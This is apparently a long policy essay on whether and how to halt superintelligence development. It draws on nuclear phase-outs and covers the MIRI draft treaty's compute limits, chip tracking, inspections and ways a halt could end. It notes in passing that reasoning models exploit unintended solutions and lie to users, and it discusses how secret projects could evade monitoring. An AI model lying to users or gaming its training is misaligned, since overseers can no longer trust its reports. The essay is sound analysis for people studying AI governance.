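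In June a group of former plant managers urged Merz to reactivate Germany's closed nuclear plants, citing a report, written partly by a pro-nuclear group, that up to 14 reactors were recoverable. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) quotes their admission that the plants' owners "have no interest in resuming reactor operation" under current rules. The owners are dismantling the reactors, and Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026) summarises a government finding in November that they can meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

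Other European countries are moving back toward nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Spain has planned since 2019 to close plants that supply about a fifth of its electricity, but conservative parties that favour nuclear power won its general election in November 2026. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that energy did not decide the Spanish vote, and treats Germany as the big remaining question.

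### What replaced the German reactors

Jarvis and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of what the closures cost. They trained a machine-learning program on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather, prices and the output of power plants. They then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of closing ten reactors. Simply comparing Germany before and after 2011 would also have captured the effects of changes in fuel prices, demand and the supply of wind and solar power.

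Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The 2020 draft estimated that the phaseout cost Germany about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of that cost coming from deaths caused by air pollution. It estimated 1,100 such deaths a year, as Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports. At that rate, the closures would have caused 4,000 deaths, the number Russell attributes to Chernobyl, in less than four years.

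The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, from the equivalent of about €11 billion in the draft. The total also depends on how economists value a life. The draft's pollution cost of $8.7 billion works out at about $8 million per death. Air pollution mostly kills people who are already old or ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths would probably give a smaller total.

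A more serious criticism is that the study takes the growth of renewable power as given. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, and the study claims that their output would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open. Renewable capacity more than doubled in those years, from 52 to 112 gigawatts. If the decision to give up nuclear power made politicians and investors keener on wind and solar, some of that growth resulted from the decision, and the closures did less harm than the study estimates. But nobody has shown that Germany had to close its reactors to build the same wind farms.

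Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. At the worldwide historical rate of one meltdown in about 3,500 reactor-years, ten reactors would have one about every 350 years. Paying €3 billion to €8 billion a year to prevent that meltdown would be worthwhile only if it would cost roughly €1 trillion to €3 trillion. The Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima is under €200 billion, and much higher independent estimates are still below €1 trillion.

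WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives larger totals for the harm, estimating 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its figures are weaker evidence than those of Jarvis and colleagues. They also cannot be projected far into the future, because German coal plants now produce less than half of what they did in 2010.

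Closing Germany's last three reactors probably had a modest effect on electricity prices. Robert Habeck, the Green minister who oversaw the closures, conceded in December 2026 that keeping the reactors would have lowered power prices, but only by a low single-digit percentage, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Habeck räumt ein* (2026). Habeck has an obvious interest in giving a low figure. Still, the loss of Russian gas was a much larger shock, and critics who blame the phase-out for Germany's industrial troubles often don't separate the effects of the two.

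### Japan's shutdown and deaths from cold

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Reactors stopped for routine inspections, and national and local authorities, rather than any single law, kept them from restarting. By May 2012 all were off. Two later ran for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

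Japan's new regulator wrote stricter standards in 2013, and each owner had to show that its reactor met them. By early 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, including one that belongs to Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the Fukushima plant. Owners have decided to close 21 others permanently. The government now wants nuclear power to supply about a fifth of electricity by 2040.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied how the shutdown affected people's health. Power companies replaced the reactors with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices, by much more in some regions than in others. The researchers found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In 21 large cities, with 28% of the population, higher prices caused an estimated 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. Officials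 had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima, and radiation had killed almost nobody. Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident had.

That comparison was close even then. The official count for Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, so the conclusion now holds only if the rest of Japan was affected as much as the cities were, which would bring the deaths from cold to about 4,600. The estimate may also be too high, because the government was urging people to save electricity and some may have turned down their heating for that reason rather than because of the price. On the other hand, the study leaves out deaths caused by smoke from burning the extra fossil fuel.

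The comparison is also logically flawed, because closing reactors could not save anyone who had already died in the evacuation. It was meant to prevent the next accident, so the deaths from cold should be compared with the deaths that further accidents would have caused. That number is probably small, since another Fukushima within four years was unlikely, but Neidell and colleagues' headline comparison did not include it. When a journal published the study in 2021, the title and abstract no longer mentioned the precautionary principle or claimed that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

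### California's unmet condition

In June 1976 Californians voted two to one against a ballot measure that would have severely limited nuclear plants. Just before the vote, the state legislature had passed a milder alternative. It barred new plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of used fuel permanently. The law did not affect plants already under construction.

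The condition sounded reasonable, and many people expected the federal government to meet it within a few years. But the United States still has no permanent store for used nuclear fuel from power stations, and the moratorium was still in force in 2026, fifty years later. Power companies that wanted to build in California could not end it, because only the federal government could meet the condition. In 2022, however, the state legislature voted to keep California's one remaining nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, which started up in the 1980s, open for five years beyond its planned closure in 2025.

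### How far the nuclear lessons hold

Democracies can evidently stop a profitable technology. German reactors cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run in 2011, and the wholesale price of power had averaged about $71 the year before. The government closed them anyway and later agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. But the German phase-out took more than two decades from the first agreement to the last closure, and none of these governments had to stop an industry in the middle of a boom. Germany's industry was no longer growing, since its newest reactor had started up in 1989, and California acted when American power companies were already losing interest in new plants.

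The evidence that a temporary halt can become permanent is more mixed than the German case suggests. Merkel's three-month moratorium lasted because it restored a policy that most Germans wanted and had been law until a few months earlier. A similar pause might well have ended on time in a country without such a policy. California is the better example because its legislature set a condition for ending the halt, and the halt still continued for decades.

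Halts in other fields have ended. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombined DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years under new safety rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding them in 2017 with a new review process. In those cases, as in Japan, somebody wrote rules that an applicant could meet. Germany's moratorium had an end date but no test that a reactor could pass, so even a fairly favourable safety report did little to help the owners. California set a test, but owners had no way to meet it themselves.

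The best-supported lesson is the third, that the harm of stopping a technology depends on what replaces it. Closing a reactor does little damage if wind power or another reactor replaces it, but a good deal if coal replaces it or people go without heating. Researchers and their critics disagree mainly about what the replacement was. A government can therefore reduce the harm by preparing substitutes beforehand. Germany partly did this, but Japan could not because it stopped after a sudden accident.

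### What carries over to AI

A ban on superintelligence would resemble California's moratorium more than Germany's closures, because it would prevent new systems and leave existing ones in use. Nobody depends on a superintelligence yet, and existing models and human workers would carry on with the work it might have done. People would miss out on the improvements it could have brought, and that loss could be very large. Most of the harm Jarvis and colleagues found was also a missed improvement, since coal output stayed level when it could have fallen. But reactors had fairly close substitutes, because electricity is the same whatever produces it, while a superintelligence would have no substitute if only it could find certain cures.

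Each country that halted nuclear power also gained some safety without needing other countries to act. Germany removed the danger from its own plants, and no reactor abroad became more dangerous as a result, although France still has 57 reactors and an accident at one near the border could contaminate German land. A halt on AI in one country would not provide even that partial safety. If a foreign or secret project with weaker safeguards took the lead, it would replace the halted work, and the third lesson would apply strongly.

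The verdict that stopping was a mistake carries over least to AI. Jarvis and colleagues could reach it because the harm from even the worst reactor accident is limited, while the harm from extinction has no comparable limit. Someone who thinks Germany was wrong can therefore consistently support a halt on AI. Germany's mistake does show how easily voters can fear a vivid danger more than a familiar one that kills more people, but not whether they are making the same error about superintelligence.

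### An indefinite pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote with Scher) warned that a pause on AI might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany was one of his examples. He expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because he knew of no way to prove that a new system was safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. Workers who feared for their jobs might also want the pause to continue. The longer it lasted, the more hardware would accumulate, and the more dangerous it would look to end the pause.

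Barnett worried more about what a long pause would require. The price of computing had been halving every two to three years, and in computer vision, better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued for a decade, a training run would cost less than a hundred-thousandth of its original price. Barnett concluded that to keep up a pause for more than a few decades, governments would probably have to create a global police state that could suppress the exchange of ideas as well as the sale of chips. He was unsure of this, and said he would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that it was.

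The opposing argument, also from 2023, is that a world without advanced AI would probably cope. Between 1978 and 2013, when construction began at Vogtle, no American company started building a reactor that it later finished. The industry stalled, for reasons that included regulation and cost, but the rest of the economy kept growing. The halt did not lead to the war, economic collapse or tyranny that people told of it in 1978 might have predicted. Societies have also held back human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos with ordinary laws, professional disapproval and a few prosecutions. Research depends on rare clusters of skilled people and investors, and it often withers under heavy restrictions instead of moving abroad. On this view, progress in AI methods would slow sharply during a halt as money and talent went elsewhere, and Barnett was wrong to project past trends forward.

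The nuclear cases support the muddling view of life during a halt, since Germany remained a democracy and California remained rich. They are weaker evidence on whether ordinary laws could maintain a halt worldwide, because neither government needed to stop anyone beyond its borders. The muddling argument also assumed that politicians could not tell AI's promises from the hype around other technologies. That was more plausible in 2023 than in June 2026, when the American government used export controls to pull two models from the market. A state that takes AI this seriously has more reason to cheat on a halt than any state ever had to build reactors secretly and sell the electricity.

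Barnett's two fears also conflict. If a long pause would need a world police state, and most governments would rather allow AI than live under one, the pause would be more likely to collapse than to last. The muddling argument is most convincing for a halt of about fifty years, roughly as long as its historical examples, and only if AI methods stagnate during the halt. If researchers keep improving them on ordinary computers, governments will have to choose between the surveillance Barnett fears and letting the halt fail.

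## What a halt would have to control, and how it would end

How much surveillance a halt needs depends on what it has to control. The most detailed design is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit whose founder co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's 15 articles cover training, chips, research, inspections and the use of force. The agreement would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

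### Training and chips

The draft limits the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | no approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | inspectors must approve it first and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | forbidden, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | forbidden |

In the middle range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data before training. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose 10²⁴ because they expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of 2025, with some margin for better methods.

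Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster no larger than that could not easily break the limit on operations. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

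Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Intelligence agencies can detect a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and power consumption, and could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, though a government can search its own country using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

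They would also have to check what the chips were doing, since running an existing model would stay legal. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Chips that securely report their own use could eventually replace most inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think these are two to five years away. Until then, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

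### Inspections and force

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other, and all parties would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the best able to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

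A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure, trade restrictions and other sanctions. If those failed, any party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build a superintelligence.

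### What stays legal, and at what cost

People could keep using ChatGPT and other existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Factories could keep making AI chips, and companies could keep developing specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars, from the limit on training.

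Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would have substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI abilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the powers granted for monitoring chips and tracking researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse.

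In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. That assumption already looks out of date. By November 2026, AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. An agreement signed now would have to forbid some uses of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that checking how people use a model is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

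### Why a limit on computing erodes

Because algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. The table shows what a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow over time at each rate, measured by the operations an equally capable model would have needed at the start. It also shows how small a cluster inspectors would have to monitor to maintain the initial level of protection.

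| Years after the start | Limit allows, at threefold | Limit allows, at sixfold | H100s to monitor, at threefold | H100s to monitor, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. After about two years and seven months of sixfold annual progress, developers could train models like those within a limit of 10²⁴. The draft's safety margin has probably shrunk a good deal already. After one year at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what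 took 6 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek-R1 used, when Scher and colleagues published the draft.

Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate. But at the sixfold rate they would have to monitor individual chips within two years, and weaker hardware soon after. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, a 2017 design that underlies today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Inspectors might get little warning of a similar invention during a halt. A completely different approach to AI might barely need specialised chips.

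The table may exaggerate the problem, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a strict limit on chips would slow the improvement of methods too. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in ability, but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Carlsmith thinks that a large group of committed countries could use limits on computing to hold off world-ending AI for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. He calculates that if the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 15 months.

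### Watching research

To last longer, a halt has to slow improvements in methods, so the draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

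American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, check where former frontier researchers were working and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also check the training runs they approved for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research. The number of people to watch may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

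A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on uranium or chips. Nuclear inspectors monitor materials and buildings, with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals around the world. Inspectors could similarly look for the factories, electricity and cooling that chips need. But a better training method may be a short piece of code that a few people can test on legal hardware, memorize and take across a border. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so fewer could inform on it.

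Carlsmith expects that a committed government could deter most forbidden research within its own borders but would find it much harder to prove this to a rival. He compares the problem to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite the treaty. He also warns that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no secret project existed anywhere would be "extremely scary in itself". Governments would therefore have to choose between a halt of a few years, which they could enforce mainly by controlling chips, and a much longer one, which would require watching people closely.

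### Limiting perplexity instead

Another option is to limit how capable AI may become, regardless of how much computing is used to train it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

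Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word, or piece of a word, the model gives a probability *p* to what actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.69 means 50%. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for several models and describes the abilities that appeared as the scores fell:

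| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 reasoned usefully in written steps |
| 0.76 | a later model produced groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as training became more efficient. It would still apply to a company that reached the score with a sixth of the computing.

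But perplexity measures only the prediction stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until late 2025.

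Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate with OpenAI, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training in which a model attempts tasks. This could make models less safe. Scher and colleagues note that today's reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, are especially likely to exploit unintended solutions and lie to users.

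Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They do propose that companies pass it only if people can still monitor what the models are doing. Pachocki suggests that companies would first need a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

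A limit on dangerous abilities would address the risk most directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help or do a large share of today's mental work. But nobody has defined such abilities in a way a determined developer could not evade, and tests can find them only after someone has built the system. It may be most practical to limit computing, which inspectors can measure beforehand, and to use perplexity and tests of ability to decide when the limit has become too loose.

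### How a halt would end

None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties that Finke examined set a test for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the treaty ended two years later. The United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept the withdrawal as valid.

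An AI agreement that ended when the danger had passed would therefore be something new. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing one by four criteria. Accuracy matters most. An accurate condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies do all they can to satisfy it and others try to keep the halt going. Sovereignty comes next, because a government that sees no way out is more likely to cheat or refuse to sign. After that come verifiability, which means that all parties can tell whether the condition holds, and precedent in earlier treaties. Finke's ratings are:

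| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | low | high | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | medium | high | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | high | low | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | medium | high | low |
| Creation of a global AI project | medium | low | high | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
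| Parties choose a condition later | not rated | high | not rated | medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke rates only this condition high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one case, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's defences against misuse, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early. A panel of experts could weigh the evidence more broadly, but governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept.

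The absence of incidents is easier to check but provides little evidence about systems that the halt has prevented anyone from building. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken four months, so members could respond if an outsider started building one.

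Scher and colleagues propose stricter conditions. They suggest that researchers should first have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions supply some of the detail missing from the Statement on Superintelligence, but they do not specify who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough.

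The outcome if the parties disagree may matter more than the conditions for ending the halt. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues unless the Executive Council agrees to change it, so the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely by refusing. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Companies that expected this would spend the last years of the halt preparing to race. Finke also assumes a limit on computing with no ban on research. At the sixfold rate, the limit would be nearly 8,000 times looser by the end of the fifth year, and the halt might have failed in practice before the parties agreed how to end it.

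### Approving the next step

Carlsmith distinguishes between "red-lighting", which means stopping progress, and "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. Most proposals concentrate on red-lighting. He would prefer a system that sets a safety standard for each new level of ability and lets developers continue when they meet it, because he doubts that one long pause would solve the problem for good.

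Within one country, this could work much like reactor licensing. A company would submit its safety case to a regulator that kept the company's secrets and had no AI project of its own. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body for rival countries. An international agency would need to know how an American model worked in order to judge it, and the American government would assume that any Chinese staff might pass the details on. Leaked methods could help secret projects and shorten the time the halt stayed effective.

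Anthropic already worries about this. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that studies AI models, published a review of how fast the company was developing its systems. Anthropic removed many details from the review, partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem by allowing only approved methods in the training runs that inspectors examine, so there would be fewer secrets to steal. That would not help once a developer wanted approval for a new method. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage. Carlsmith thinks AI might eventually help check a model without revealing how it works, though nobody has shown that this would satisfy rival governments.

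The time needed before approval also depends on what people do during the halt. Carlsmith would use AI systems to speed up alignment research, and this approach requires a lot of computing power and access to capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead try to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to smarter researchers. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancement to take more than a decade. A halt of that length would almost certainly need the strict controls on research that are difficult to verify.

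### A jump when the halt lifts

Opponents argue that a halt could make progress more sudden. *We're Not Ready* describes a ban on large training runs that still lets companies improve their methods and build more hardware. When the ban ended, or someone found a way round it, progress might be "much faster than the default" and the international race more intense.

Suppose governments limit training to 10²⁴ operations for five years while methods improve threefold a year. By the end, the best legal model would be as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. If the limit then ended and a company trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, the result would match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁸ today. This hundredfold increase in computation would happen in a single step, with no intermediate models to learn from.

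Supporters of a halt can reply that most of these improvements would have arrived sooner without one. Governments could also relax the limit gradually, as Finke proposes. If they tripled it every six months, the hundredfold step would take a little over two years, and researchers could study each new generation before the next arrived. The MIRI draft would reduce the jump further by restricting research on methods and chips, and by letting the Executive Council limit AI chip production.

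This is a good answer for a halt that ends on schedule, but it offers no protection if the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project would build a superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement and building one themselves. Nobody would then raise the limit gradually. The danger of a jump is greatest for a halt that controls chips well but research badly, because unused improvements would build up until the halt failed.

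### Who would hold power

A halt would also give somebody the power to decide what everyone else may build. In the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would hold most of that power. If the two agreed on an amendment, they could change the rules for the rest of the world, whatever the other parties recommended.

Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This is a strong argument against an unregulated race but a weaker one against national licensing, since a national regulator can stop a project without controlling AI in other countries. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, making their decisions public and setting an expiry date for their powers. An expiry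 date would make abuse less likely to become permanent, but would also make a halt of several decades harder to maintain.

A halt would also protect the leading companies from new competitors. They could keep selling the models they had already trained, while a newcomer could not legally train anything as large. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would limit this advantage, because other businesses could run them in monitored data centres and sell access. But these models would be less capable than the best private ones, and the limit on further training would keep newcomers from improving them much.

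A monopoly on research could be more dangerous than one on sales. Someone would have to study systems beyond the limit to show that they were safe, and the MIRI draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. It also describes a global project that would eventually continue development. Such a project would end the race between companies, but Finke warns that it could become powerful compared with any single country. If the halt could end only when certain countries had joined, each of them could prolong it by staying out. Governments could license several separate teams and have outsiders check their results, so that no team decided whether its own work was safe. But each additional team could leak dangerous methods.

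## Whether rival states would stop

The MIRI draft depends on both the United States and China joining, since they have nearly all the leading AI companies. Critics of a ban doubt that both would. If only one stopped, the danger would remain because the other would still be trying to build a superintelligence. The country that continued would also take the lead, and the one that stopped would have less say over how its rival built or used the system.

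This objection combines two fears that lead to different views on whether America should stop alone. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might still want America to stop first, since superintelligence would probably arrive later if the fastest companies quit, although a Chinese project might take less care. Someone who mainly fears domination by the Chinese Communist Party would see the same delay as a loss. Amodei has both fears. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

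### How long the American lead would last

The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates are similar. An American government test centre put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that two leading Chinese models lagged by four to seven months in skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter controls on chips and copying might widen the general gap, then three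 to six months, to nine months.

Some well-known reports suggest there is hardly any gap. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a similar finding by Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test. But on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. A percentage gap depends heavily on the test, because strong models score similarly on questions that most of them can answer. A lag in months is more useful here, since it indicates how long one country could pause before the other caught up.

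If American companies halted completely and Chinese companies kept up their present speed, the Chinese companies would therefore catch up in roughly seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two reasons to expect it to take somewhat longer. First, American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so their true lead may be about two months longer. Second, Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. They buy training material once it is cheaper, pick up published ideas and use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation alone seems to cut that lead in half.

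ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead, because its followers would have fewer new advances to learn from. This is a good argument for pacing but a much weaker one for a ban. Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models until they matched them, and then continue more slowly on their own, so an indefinite halt would eventually erase any lead.

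Seven months would not reduce the risk much either. In the earlier illustration, where a 10% risk falls by a fifth each year, it would fall to 8.8%. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, thinks a reduction that large would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. On either view, a halt long enough to achieve its purpose would have to include China.

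### A game between two states

The race objection assumes that each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of *C*, whichever of them caused it, and *C* can be greater than 1. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

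The odds of winning depend on the capability gap, Δ, and on uncertainty, σ. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is 50% if the two are level and close to 100% if the gap is large compared with the uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = 0.15/σ.

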